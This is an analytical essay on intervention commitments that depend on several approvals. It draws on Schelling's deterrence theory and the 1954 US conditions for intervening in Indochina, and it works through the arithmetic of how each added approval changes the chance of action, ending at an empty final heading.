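# Intervention commitments that depend on several approvals

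## What is an intervention commitment with several approval conditions?

An intervention commitment is a promise to step into a situation if a stated event occurs. Often the party that makes it adds that it will act only if certain others agree. For example, a government might announce that it will send an army to defend its eastern neighbour if anyone invades, provided that its own legislature consents and two named allies also send troops. The United States set conditions of roughly this kind for intervening in Indochina in 1954.

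The invasion is the trigger event, the outside event that activates the commitment. The legislature's consent and the allies' participation are approval conditions, decisions the government also needs from named parties before it acts. Sending the army is the action. The government that makes the announcement is the committer, the state it hopes to deter is the challenger, and the legislature and the allies are approvers.

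The trigger event and the approvals are different kinds of condition, although the announcement introduces them all with "if" or "provided that". The trigger is something the challenger does, and outsiders can usually see whether it has happened. An approval is a choice that somebody else makes for their own reasons. If no invasion comes, nobody has been let down, but if one comes and an ally declines, the challenger may overrun the neighbour even though the committer has, strictly speaking, kept its word. The two kinds of approver in the example also differ slightly, because the legislature only has to say yes, while an ally must also send troops.

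### Deterrence, threats and promises

To deter is to prevent an action by making someone fear the consequences. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, contrasted deterrence with what he called compellence, the use of a threat to make an opponent do something. Someone who wants to deter an opponent sets up a threat and waits, indefinitely if necessary, because the opponent has the next move. Compellence requires starting an action and continuing it until the opponent gives way, so it needs a deadline and some statement of how much the opponent must concede.

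The government in the example wants to deter an invasion. If the invasion happens anyway, its army will have to drive the invader out, which is compellence, and the government will have to decide all at once how far to push the invader back, by when, and what losses to accept. An approver who is asked only then faces a much harder request than the original announcement suggested, because expelling an invader may mean going to war, whereas successful deterrence requires little.

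Credibility is the probability that the challenger assigns to the committer acting if the trigger event occurs. A sincere commitment therefore doesn't deter a challenger who doubts it or has never heard of it. Military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities, but Schelling said deterrence is about intentions. He took the national border as a rough dividing line between commitments that are readily believed and those that a government has to work to make credible. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Intervention commitments nearly always concern places outside the committer's borders, so the government has to work to make them credible.

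Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used "threat" only for a statement of the form "if you do this, I will do that" which the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry out when the moment came. He suggested "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway, since the speaker is then only passing on true information. A promise is a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses, but Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the adversary must not have the power to release the speaker from a threat.

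A single announcement can be several of these things at once. The government's policy is a threat to the challenger and a promise to the neighbour, who could waive the promise by asking the army to stay at home. For the two allies, it is closer to an offer to go if they do.

A threat also implies a promise not to attack if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will keep him safe, and a challenger that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike early. Approval conditions probably make the promise more believable, because the challenger can see that an army that cannot move without a parliamentary vote and two foreign contingents is poorly suited to a surprise attack.

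### Two meanings of "tripwire"

In writing on deterrence the word *tripwire* has two uses, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

One use refers to a small force that a government stations where an invader would have to fight it, without expecting the force to win. The standard example is the Cold War garrison in West Berlin, which included some 7,000 Americans and faced the whole Red Army. Explaining what these troops could do, Schelling wrote, "Bluntly, they can die," and die in a way that would make it impossible for the United States to let the matter rest. The lecture text *Credible Commitments* likewise explains that American forces were in Europe generally to ensure that the Americans would actually want to respond. Schelling borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison to the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break, but not without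 making noise. Scholars disagree about how well such deployments deter in practice.

The other use refers to a threshold, an observable event that sets off a prearranged response. In a footnote, Schelling recorded a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order issued to every soldier in April 1940 was similar. He thought both had more to do with discipline and morale than with impressing a foreign enemy, though an enemy who knew of them would have had reason to take them into account.

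After an attack on a garrison, the government at home still has to decide whether to intervene, under pressure that it created in advance by stationing troops there. A standing order to mobilise removes that decision, or at least moves it to officers who already have their instructions. It is clearer to use *tripwire* for the threshold and *tripwire force* for the troops.

### Giving up choice, and getting it back

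The garrison and the standing order both leave the committer less free. Schelling stated the general idea as the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

A challenger deciding whether to invade considers what the committer will want to do afterwards. Very often the committer will want to do little, because the neighbour has already fallen and a war would hurt both sides. If the committer will still be free to choose, the challenger can expect to get away with the invasion. So the committer has to give up its freedom to choose beforehand, and do so visibly. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this must plan for a fight. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the other side now has the "last clear chance" to avoid the fight. He thought that deterrence usually fails because someone has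 spotted an option that the committer forgot to remove.

A committer can remove the option of backing down in several ways. A driver can go too fast to stop. A government can stake so much prestige on acting that backing down would be worse for it than fighting. Or the committer can irrevocably hand the decision to someone who will want to go through with it. Schelling mentioned giving sadists the authority to punish, and transferring one's claims to an insurance company, which has to consider later claimants and so will sue where a private citizen might settle.

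An approval condition differs from the last of these, although both give the decision to someone else. The insurance company has its own reason to act and can do so without further permission. An approver may not want to act, and it can usually stop the army but cannot send it.

Once an invasion has begun, the threat to intervene has failed and no longer deters, and, as Schelling observed, both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it. Any loophole the challenger could see beforehand will already have made the threat less credible. An approval condition is an unusually comfortable loophole, because the government pledged its reputation to intervening if the legislature and the allies agreed. When one of them refuses, the government can stay out without the loss of reputation that was supposed to hold it to its word. A reluctant government might even encourage the refusal in private.

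The challenger can also try to influence the approvers' decisions. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, which partly shifts the negotiation to the third party. Betting with several people makes this harder, because the seller must then buy off every one of them. Adding approvers has the opposite effect if every approval is necessary, because the challenger needs only one refusal and has more people from whom to seek it.

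Needing a legislature's approval weakens a government's threat to intervene, even though it can make a government a tougher negotiator. Schelling observed that an American delegation whose position is fixed by law, at a time when Congress plainly will not reconvene to change it, can refuse concessions that a freer delegation would end up granting. The delegation benefits because it cannot concede without a vote. A government that threatens to intervene needs to be unable to stay out, but if it cannot act without a vote, it stays out unless the legislature approves.

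Schelling also thought that a threat could work without being certain, which complicates the matter. He came to describe the forces in Europe as a graduated series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that an advancing enemy ran a growing risk of general war that neither side fully controlled. He added that in any government short of a complete dictatorship, several people with different values and different estimates of the enemy share in a grave decision, and nobody can work out in advance what they will do. Could doubt about the approvers frighten a challenger in the same way?

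Uncertainty about whether the approvals will be given may deter a challenger to some extent. For Schelling, keeping an enemy guessing works when the outcome is partly out of the committer's hands. If the committer is still free to decide, the threat looks like a bluff, because the enemy can guess what the committer will choose. Approval conditions fall between these two cases. The committer does not control the approvals, but the people who do are still making a deliberate choice, and they too may prefer peace once the neighbour is lost. The challenger's estimate of whether the committer will intervene will depend on who those people are and whether they have already stated their position.

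### Who approves, and when

Approvals differ in who gives them and in whether they come before or after the trigger event. These are the possibilities for the imagined government.

| Who holds the approval | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| The committer's own institutions | The legislature passes a standing authorisation | The legislature debates while the fighting goes on |
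| Partners | Allies sign a treaty and station units on the spot | Each ally's cabinet decides whether to send troops |
| A neutral body | A council settles what would justify intervention | The council examines the facts and rules on them |
| The challenger or its friends | They accept the terms as part of a settlement | A friend of the challenger votes on the council |

The committer's own institutions share most of its stakes. If the invader kills the country's soldiers, the legislature feels almost as much pressure as the government, so a tripwire force can work on it too. Such a force puts much less pressure on an ally with no troops in the line of fire. Allies would bear their own losses, each would rather the others went first, and the challenger can bribe or frighten them one at a time. A neutral body has less reason to back down, but it also has less reason to act quickly, and the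 challenger can argue to it that no invasion took place. If the approval belongs to the challenger or to a state that does its bidding, the challenger can release the committer from its commitment, and by Schelling's test little of the threat remains.

When an approval is given can matter as much as who gives it. Congress passed its Formosa resolution in 1955, before any attack on the island, and Schelling read it, together with the treaty of the same period, as a public ritual by which the United States bound itself more tightly than before. Voting early removed a way out that the United States would have kept if Congress had waited until an attack was under way. The request to Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime had a similar effect, because once Congress agreed, the presence of the troops committed the United States to Europe's defense.

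Schelling warned that if a legislature passes resolutions approving intervention in advance for every small territory, the resolutions will carry less weight. Advance approval also allows a government to send the army but does not oblige it to. And if an approver can withdraw its consent when the time comes to intervene, the intervention still partly depends on that approver.

### Deterring a challenger and moving together

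Approvals after the event greatly weaken a threat, but constitutions sometimes require them. Another reason to include them is that a commitment can do more than deter a challenger. It can also get partners to act together when none of them would act alone.

Both purposes appear in Schelling's small model of a gunman with six bullets who holds up twenty men. The men can overwhelm him if they are willing to lose six. They can beat him without losing anyone if they visibly commit to rushing him and promise to spare his life afterwards. But they must agree among themselves before they can threaten him, so he can block the threat by vowing to shoot any two who talk together. He can also announce that he will shoot the first man to move first, which leaves them stuck unless they find a way to move simultaneously.

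The clause about the two allies addresses that difficulty because it means no state has to take the lead alone. But the challenger can also learn from the clause how few of these states it has to scare.

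## What happened when the United States set conditions for intervening in Indochina in 1954?

By early 1954 France, with heavy American aid, had been fighting the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence, for more than seven years. It had promised independence to Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, which diplomats called the Associated States, but wanted to keep them inside the French Union, the body that had replaced its empire. France was now relying heavily on a garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in north-west Vietnam. General Vo Nguyen Giap had surrounded it with over 35,000 soldiers and at least 100 artillery pieces, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu*, and he attacked on 13 March. His artillery soon closed the airfield, leaving the French dependent on parachute drops. A conference on Korea and Indochina was due to open at Geneva in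 late April, and both sides expected the battle to affect the bargaining there.

### The first conditions

President Eisenhower had his own conditions before anyone consulted Congress. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 190th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records him saying on 25 March that it was "simply academic" to imagine intervening without Congress. He wanted either the United Nations to act or Vietnam to invite particular countries in by treaty, and he was certain that the Vietnamese had to welcome the intervention.

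On 29 March 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave a speech calling for "united action" in South-East Asia. Dulles later said he meant it to strengthen French resolve and to help protect the rest of the region if Indochina fell. At that stage, united action was more a plan for a coalition than for a war.

The first idea was to go to Congress early, and on 2 April Dulles showed the president a draft resolution. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Dulles described the authority he sought as a deterrent that would also put him in a strong position to bring in Britain, Thailand, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. He also wanted those countries to take part because Congress and the public would expect it. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, thought the resolution would "fill our hand" for negotiating with France and Britain, and Dulles agreed.

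A meeting the next day with eight congressional leaders reversed the order. Dulles reported the result to the National Security Council on 6 April, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). He said Congress would not authorise the United States to act alone and would support intervention only on three conditions. The intervention had to be by a coalition including the free nations of South-East Asia, the Philippines and the British Commonwealth nations. France had to speed up independence for the Associated States. France also had to agree not to withdraw its forces once American forces went in.

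Dulles now saw no use in going to Congress until he had a coalition that accepted these terms, and Eisenhower confirmed that the coalition would come first. This delayed the congressional resolution, which was supposed to help win the allies, until after they had agreed. Dulles tried to get around this by predicting Congress's approval. He told the council he felt sure enough of it to promise other governments that Congress would let the United States take part if they joined.

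Dulles did not describe Congress's terms consistently. According to the State Department's *Record of the Secretary of State's Briefing for Members of Congress* (1954), he said on 5 May the 3 April meeting had concluded that France must do more to meet three older conditions for American aid: independence for the Associated States, rapid development of local armies and a good military plan. Other countries, Britain in particular, also had to join. This version omits the demand that French troops stay. Allies who heard the terms from Dulles could not easily have told which were firm demands by Congress and which were his own.

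The event that would trigger intervention was even less clearly defined. Vice President Nixon pointed out on 6 April that the trouble had come from civil war and that, unlike in Korea, no aggressor had crossed a national boundary. Existing policy covered open Chinese aggression, such as sending in aircraft, though Dulles thought the president would have to go to Congress even then. The United States had no prearranged response to the Viet Minh capturing a French fortress.

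### The air strike that France expected

Late on Sunday 4 April, the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, and his foreign minister, Georges Bidault, summoned the American ambassador, Douglas Dillon. They asked for immediate strikes by American carrier aircraft at Dien Bien Phu. Two days earlier, Dillon (1954) had reported a much smaller idea from the French defence minister, who wanted to borrow an American carrier and have French pilots fly from it.

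The French explained that General Paul Ely, the head of their armed forces, had returned from Washington with a personal assurance from Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dillon's telegram, *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* (1954), relayed their account that Radford had said "he would do his best to obtain such help" if the situation required naval air support. Ely repeated the claim in his memoirs, but according to an editors' note to the telegram, the American records of his meetings contain no such assurance.

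Even on the French account, Radford had promised only to argue for a strike, and he may have done so. According to *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)* (Ridgway, 1954), Radford asked the service chiefs on 31 March, apparently on his own authority, whether they should recommend an immediate offer of air support. General Ridgway answered with an "emphatic and immediate 'No'". The air force chief said yes, provided that France accepted American command of the air and naval units and American leadership in training troops, according to *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)* (Twining, 1954). By 2 April Radford was telling Eisenhower that the battle did not call for American participation and that he had nothing specific in mind.

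Radford (1954), in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Radford)*, wrote on 10 April that he was "at a loss" to understand Ely's impression, and he suspected the French of preparing an excuse. Ely's assistant told Radford that the French government now considered its request a "blunder" because it had asked for immediate help and received a proposal for long-range political action that would come too late. It seems most likely that Ely took one official's willingness to press for a strike as a sign of what the U.S. government would do, though the records do not rule out that he received a more explicit promise or that the French invented one.

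Later American remarks kept French hopes of intervention alive. On 24 April Dulles told Laniel that help might take "maybe three, four or five weeks". Dillon reported on 27 April that, as a result, the French were making every effort to hold the fortress for at least three weeks, hoping that Washington would find a constitutional way to act. Two days later Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith proposed hinting to the French that the United States had not made a final decision, because this "would help to keep the French going". Eisenhower approved. Mediapart (2014) also repeats a French diplomat's recollection that Dulles asked Bidault whether he would like two atomic bombs.

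### Britain declines, and the fortress falls

Dulles flew to London and Paris in mid-April and came back with agreements to examine a collective defence of South-East Asia. He called the interested ambassadors to a meeting on 20 April. On Easter Sunday, two days before the meeting, the British ambassador told Dulles that he was under instructions from the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, not to attend. Dulles hid the embarrassment by inviting the countries that had fought on the American side in Korea instead.

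Soon afterwards in Paris, Bidault showed Dulles a message with a warning that Dien Bien Phu would fall within 48 hours without an American strike. Dulles repeated his conditions. Bidault replied that there would be time to discuss them if the fortress survived, but no point if it fell, because France would then be finished in Indochina. Each man had a reasonable case, since the conditions concerned the politics of a long war and France needed aircraft that week.

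Eden went home to consult, and the British cabinet decided to promise nothing until the Geneva conference was over. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 194th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records Radford's report on 29 April about his dinner with Winston Churchill. The prime minister said that the British people, having let India go, would not be interested in holding Indochina for France, and he talked at length about the atomic threat to Britain. The British also rated the risk of a wider war with China higher than the Americans did.

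After Britain's refusal, Nixon complained to the council that doing no more would be "tantamount to giving Britain a veto". Smith suggested that some Asian states might join even without Britain, and that this would satisfy Congress's basic demand for concerted action. Eisenhower answered that he had hoped for something like that until Australia withdrew. Still, the council agreed to keep organising a coalition without waiting for the British.

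Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May, and the Geneva conference turned to Indochina the next day. Dillon (1954) wrote that since the United States had been unable to answer the French request, it now had to fully support the best settlement France could get. Anything else, he wrote, would seem illogical to the French and further damage American prestige.

### The written conditions of May and June

Talks about intervention continued after the fortress fell, and in some ways became more serious, because the French could now discuss a longer campaign. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 195th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records that on 6 May Dulles named four points on which France had to agree, and said that if it did, the United States might intervene, gambling that Britain would follow. Five days later he sent Dillon a full list, approved by Eisenhower, in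 the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954). The table compares that list with the earlier and later positions.

| Condition | Who raised it early | Late March to early April | 11 May | Mid-May to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Eisenhower and Dulles | Congress must consent, after a coalition forms | The president asks for authority once he can say that the other conditions hold or will hold | Dulles plans to consult leaders before Laniel goes to his cabinet |
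| Allies | Eisenhower, then congressional leaders | A coalition including South-East Asian and Commonwealth nations | Thailand and the Philippines accept at once; Australia and New Zealand probably follow after Australia's election; Britain joins or acquiesces | Thailand and the Philippines are essential; assurances from other governments are still missing on 2 June |
| Independence | Congressional leaders, echoing older aid terms | France speeds up its programme | Complete independence, with a right to leave the French Union at any time | The wording may change, but independence must be complete |
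| French troops | Congressional leaders | France does not pull out if the Americans go in | No withdrawal during united action; American forces, mainly air and sea, add to French ones | No change |
| Training and command | Twining, then Dulles | American air and naval command; American leadership in training | Agreement on training local troops and on a command structure | Military talks continue |
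| Invitation | Eisenhower | The Vietnamese must welcome intervention | Formal requests from France and all three Associated States | Washington does not count Laniel's first comments as a formal request |
| United Nations | Eisenhower | UN action, or treaties with Vietnam instead | Some aspect goes to the UN promptly | Laos and Cambodia should join Thailand in asking for UN observers |
| French politics | Dulles | No separate condition | The cabinet accepts the terms and the National Assembly authorises or endorses them | Washington is unsure how Laniel will proceed |

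Between April and May, the demand on Britain became easier to meet, while the demands on France became harder. Dulles wanted the Assembly's endorsement because French governments fell often, and an American force, once committed, would depend on whichever government came next. Laniel's government nearly fell on 13 May, when it survived a confidence vote by 289 to 287, according to a note in *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (Dulles, 1954). During that crisis, Dillon put off presenting the conditions to Laniel.

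The clause on the right to leave the French Union caused the most trouble. Dulles believed that Thailand and the Philippines would not take part unless independence was complete. In the State Department telegram of 15 May, he said the "whole arrangement would collapse" without them, because the United States would not go in as part of a purely white Western coalition. Congress's wish for allies had therefore led to a demand that France give up its last constitutional hold on Vietnam. Dillon warned on 18 May that the French would consider the clause obviously unacceptable, and asked for a new formula.

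Other approvals also depended on one another. Dulles was counting on Australia to press Britain, but Australia could not commit itself before its election on 29 May. Britain was more likely to acquiesce once the Geneva conference had failed. France preferred to see what the conference produced before inviting anyone to intervene, and the Americans would not consult Britain on the new terms until France formally asked to open talks. In April, Eisenhower had also doubted that the Associated States would invite the United States unless other Asian nations came with it.

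Meanwhile the American offer was becoming less firm. On 2 June Dulles instructed Dillon to stop Laniel from implying that the two governments had reached any final agreement. Smith, who led the delegation at Geneva, had some sympathy for the French. "We make strong statements, and then qualify them," he wrote on 9 June, adding that the French were as confused about American intentions as the Americans were about theirs (State Department, *The United States Delegation to the Department of State*, 1954). The next day Dulles complained that the offer could not stay open for France to accept "one minute before midnight", in a message recorded in a footnote (State Department, 1954). On 12 June an American official in Paris told the French that when they finally decided, Washington would study whether intervention was still feasible. According to the State Department record, Bidault then asked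 whether there was any use in continuing.

By 14 June Dulles (1954) thought that Britain was more inclined to act, while France was less willing than ever to internationalise the war. He still had not entirely ruled out intervention. But Australia and New Zealand had decided against joining, and the talks stopped in mid-June, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Indochina Phase of the Geneva Conference Begins*. On 18 June Pierre Mendès France, an opponent of the war, replaced Laniel and promised a settlement within 30 days.

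### What did Eisenhower want?

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower wanted to intervene. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu* summarises the dispute. Some believe that he set conditions he expected to fail, so that he could stay out without taking the blame. Others believe that he meant to intervene and that Congress and the allies stopped him. The journalist Chalmers Roberts argued this at the time, and traced the decision not to intervene to the meeting of 3 April. A more cautious view is that there is too little evidence to tell what Eisenhower and Dulles wanted, or that they had not made up their minds.

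The minutes offer good support for the view that Eisenhower was avoiding war. He asked for congressional approval, partners and a Vietnamese invitation nine days before the congressional leaders stated their terms, so they did not force the idea on him. On 6 April he said there was "no possibility whatever" of intervening unilaterally. On 29 April Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid programme, urged him to go in even without France and Britain. Eisenhower replied that a leader without allies was "just an adventurer like Genghis Khan", and said he was frightened at the thought of American divisions scattered all over the world.

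The events of May are harder to explain if Eisenhower wanted the conditions to fail. Britain had already refused to take part, so requiring its participation would have served that aim, but he approved a list that required only its acquiescence. At the 29 April meeting he also said that if the French would stay and fight, he would agree to put Nixon's proposal, a coalition without Britain if necessary, to Congress. *Hagerty Diary, April 1, 1954* (Hagerty, 1954) records him saying at lunch that day that he might have to send planes from two carriers to bomb the besiegers, and "of course, if we did, we'd have to deny it forever". His guests included the editor of a New York newspaper, so he may have been talking for effect, but the remark is odd for a man who had privately ruled out a strike.

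Roberts's explanation has a different problem, because Eisenhower never asked Congress for authority to intervene. When Nixon told him on 6 April that Congress would do whatever the council thought necessary, Eisenhower proposed only to ask for more aircraft technicians. Dulles, too, had presented the draft resolution as a deterrent, in contrast to the immediate strike he thought Radford wanted. Britain obstructed the coalition in April, but by mid-May the main obstacle was France, which would not accept the terms.

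The record fits best with a president who had ruled out intervening alone and left the rest open. On 6 April the council postponed the decision on intervention, and on 29 April it put off its final recommendation until Dulles returned. In May Eisenhower offered to go to Congress if certain conditions were met, but they were not. This gives some support to the third view, but it doesn't show what he would have done if France had accepted everything. He might have gone to Congress or found another condition. The council's minutes are also limited evidence of his intentions, because they are summaries that an official wrote a day or two later, and Eisenhower was speaking in front of a large group of advisers. He could have said many of the same things whether he was hoping for a refusal or waiting for an answer.

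### Did the threat have any effect on the other side?

The Viet Minh kept up the siege of Dien Bien Phu after the "united action" speech and won. China did not openly enter the war, but that is weak evidence of deterrence, because Dulles had already thought on 25 March that it was unlikely to do so before the Geneva Conference. American intervention might even have brought China in. The director of central intelligence thought China probably would not respond openly if the United States intervened with enough force to defeat the Viet Minh, but the army, navy, air force and State Department intelligence chiefs thought it probably would.

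The threat does not seem to have frightened anyone much at the start of the conference. Dulles told the council on 6 May that the Soviet and Chinese foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Chou En-lai, had seemed far more confident than the Americans had expected. He had already written from Geneva that their attitude made open Chinese intervention seem more likely if the United States acted.

The French nevertheless wanted to use the threat of American intervention in bargaining. Laniel told Dillon on 9 May that only a direct threat of intervention would have a real effect on the Chinese (State Department, 1954). Dulles did not object to this use of the threat, but in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954) he also suspected that Laniel was preparing an alibi that rigorous American terms had forced France to capitulate. When the French asked for a public statement that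 the United States would consider intervening, Dulles resisted. To avoid any moral commitment, he would have had to hedge the statement so carefully that he expected it to do more harm than good. It would also have shown the other side the conditions for intervention, making the threat less useful to France.

Some American officials came to think that uncertainty about American intentions was helping the negotiations. The State Department (1954) quotes a memorandum of 31 May from the conference files that attributed any prospect of a tolerable settlement to Russian respect for the atomic bomb and fear of American intentions. The memorandum added that the military talks with France might increase the uncertainty.

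The conference ended in July with a ceasefire that divided Vietnam at the seventeenth parallel. In May, Dulles had told members of Congress that partition was unlikely and that the most hopeful formula for peace would probably lose the whole country to the communists. The Viet Minh settled for less than he had feared, perhaps partly because they worried about American intervention. But Mendès France had also come to power ready to make concessions that Laniel had refused, and by the end of June he was seeking a territorial settlement directly with the Viet Minh. The American documents record what Western officials believed about their opponents, and several of those officials had an interest in believing that the threat of intervention mattered. Chinese, Soviet and Vietnamese records would be much better evidence of whether it did.

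## How does each added condition change the chance of action?

In 1954 the United States needed Congress, France and several allies to agree at the same time, so the chance of action would have been low even if each had been likely to agree. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the chance falls with each approval a committer requires, and when it is low enough for a challenger to attack.

### The threshold

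Take again the government that has promised to defend its eastern neighbour. The challenger can stay at home, which counts as zero, or invade. An invasion brings it a gain of G if nobody intervenes and a loss of L if the government does. Write q for the probability that the government intervenes. The challenger's expected payoff from invading is then (1 − q)G − qL. It does better to stay at home when this is negative, that is, when qL is larger than (1 − q)G. Adding qG to both sides gives q(G + L) > G, so the threat deters when

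q > G/(G + L).

Suppose the neighbour is worth 4 to the challenger and the challenger's payoff from a war with the government is −6. The expected payoff from invading is then 4 − 10q, so the threshold is 0.4. A government with an even chance of fighting would deter this challenger. If the challenger valued the neighbour at 9, the threshold would be 0.6 and an even chance would not be enough.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, reprinting a 1959 lecture) uses a similar payoff table, in which one side resists or complies and the other punishes or lets the matter go. We assume for now that the government is certain to act once it has its approvals, even though carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it.

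### All of the approvals, or some of them

Suppose the legislature has a 0.7 chance of consenting, and a northern and a southern ally each have a 0.7 chance of agreeing to send troops. Suppose also that the three decisions are independent, so knowing some of them would not help the challenger predict the rest.

If the government needs only its legislature's approval, q is 0.7. If it also needs the northern ally's, q is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. That is still above 0.4, so the challenger would expect to lose 0.9 by invading. Adding the southern ally lowers q to 0.343, so the challenger expects to gain 0.57 and invades. Requiring the third approval removes the deterrent even though each approver is more likely to agree than to refuse.

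A commitment that needs three approvals, each with a probability of 0.7, falls just short of deterring, but it would deter if each probability were 0.74. The required probability rises with the number of approvers, and with ten, each would have to be about 91% likely to agree. Scholars of public administration know the same problem from domestic programmes. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (2011) traces the idea to a 1973 book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, who held that each further link between a policy's intentions and its results makes the intended result less likely.

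The southern ally would presumably add military strength as well as a chance of refusal. If its troops raised the challenger's loss from 6 to 9, the threshold would fall to 4/13, or about 0.31, and a q of 0.343 would be enough. Any loss above about 7.7 would bring the threshold below 0.343. A government that insists on a second ally therefore accepts a lower chance of intervention in return for a stronger one, which may or may not be worthwhile. Adding an approver that only votes lowers the chance without making the intervention stronger.

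Under a k-of-n rule, the government acts once any k of the n listed approvers agree. If each of three approvers has an independent 0.7 chance of agreeing, all three agree with probability 0.343, and exactly two agree with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441. A rule that requires any two of the three therefore gives a 0.784 chance of action, compared with 0.7 if the government needed only its legislature's approval. The two-of-three rule improves on a single approver only when each approver is more likely than not to agree. If each had a 0.4 chance of agreeing, the chance of action would be 0.4 with a single approver and 0.352 with any two of three.

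Often one approver cannot replace another, since an ally's consent cannot substitute for a vote that the constitution requires. A government that needs approval from its legislature and at least one of the two allies has a q of 0.7 × 0.91, or 0.637, which is still comfortably high enough to deter.

The European Union's Council of Ministers decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. Governments willing to give up their vetoes probably also wanted the legislation, so the change in voting rule may not fully explain these results.

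### When approvals depend on each other

Approvals are usually not independent, although assuming that they are is convenient. *Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence* (2025), a paper on statistical testing, explains that accurately calculating the probability that at least k of n events occur requires the complete pattern of dependence among them, which people seldom know. The events' separate probabilities still set limits on that probability.

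Suppose the crisis could go in ten equally likely ways, and each of the three approvers would agree in seven of them and refuse in three. If all three refuse in the same three cases, the government acts in the other seven, and q is 0.7. It cannot be higher, because three approvals together cannot be more likely than any one of them. If no two refusals fall in the same case, the government acts in only one of the ten cases, and q is 0.1. It cannot be lower, because nine refusals can block action in at most nine cases.

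In general, q under an all-of rule is at most the smallest of the separate probabilities of approval. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of refusal, or zero if that is negative. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, regardless of how the events depend on each other. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit this bound to George Boole.

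A similar limit applies to k-of-n rules, because the probability that at least k events occur is at most the sum of their probabilities divided by k. An any-two-of-three rule fails only if at least two approvers refuse. The three refusal probabilities sum to 0.9, so the chance of two or more refusals is at most 0.45, and q, the probability that the rule is met, is at least 0.55.

| Approvals needed | Lowest possible q | q if independent | Highest possible q | Challenger's expected payoff if independent |
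|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −3.0 |
| Two of two | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Three of three | 0.1 | 0.343 | 0.7 | +0.57 |
| Four of four | 0 | 0.240 | 0.7 | +1.60 |
| Any two of three | 0.55 | 0.784 | 1 | −3.84 |

If the government needs both of two approvals, the worst pattern of refusals leaves the challenger indifferent between invading and staying at home. If it needs any two of three, the threat deters the challenger under every pattern. If it needs all three, the threat deters under some patterns but not others. When no two approvers ever refuse at the same time, the threat fails to deter if all three must approve, but a government that needs only two approvals can always act, because at least two approvers are in favour.

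Checking the approvers two at a time does not quite establish independence. Knowing the northern ally's answer might not help predict the southern ally's, for example, while knowing both the northern ally's and the legislature's answers helps a good deal. If three approvers each refuse with probability 0.3 and are independent only in pairs, the exact bound that Ramachandra and Natarajan derive puts the chance of at least one refusal as high as 0.72, so q could be as low as 0.28. It cannot rise above 0.37, so pairwise independence is enough to show that three approvals at 0.7 will not deter this challenger.

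In practice, approvers often decide in turn. Suppose the legislature votes first and is 70% likely to consent. If it does, the northern ally is 90% likely to follow, and if both consent, the southern ally is 95% likely to join them. Then q is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.6, and the threat that requires three approvals works after all. A government in this position should start with the approver the others are most inclined to follow.

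Approvers tend to agree or refuse together when they react to the same facts. A brazen attack may persuade the legislature and both allies, and doubtful evidence about who fired first may discourage all of them. One approval makes another less likely when one ally treats the other's troops as a reason to keep its own at home, or when the terms needed to win one approver alienate another. In 1954, for example, Dulles's terms for winning over Thailand and the Philippines put off the French.

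Some approvals add no obstacle. Tsebelis defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. If three veto players are arranged in a line from the keenest on intervention to the most cautious, and the two at the ends both prefer a proposal to doing nothing, the one between them does too. Tsebelis calls the player in the middle "absorbed". If the northern ally agrees whenever the legislature and the southern ally both do, requiring its approval does not lower q, which stays at 0.49 instead of falling to 0.343.

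American legislation offers some support for this. David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important laws between periods when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress and periods when control was divided. This seems to conflict with the theory that distant veto players obstruct change. Tsebelis replied that a minority of senators can block a bill by prolonging debate, so important bills already needed support from both parties, and a president of either party would seldom veto them. His reply also suggests that approvals should be counted carefully, because Congress may be listed as one condition but has two chambers, and the Senate often needs three-fifths of its members to proceed.

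### One approval in advance

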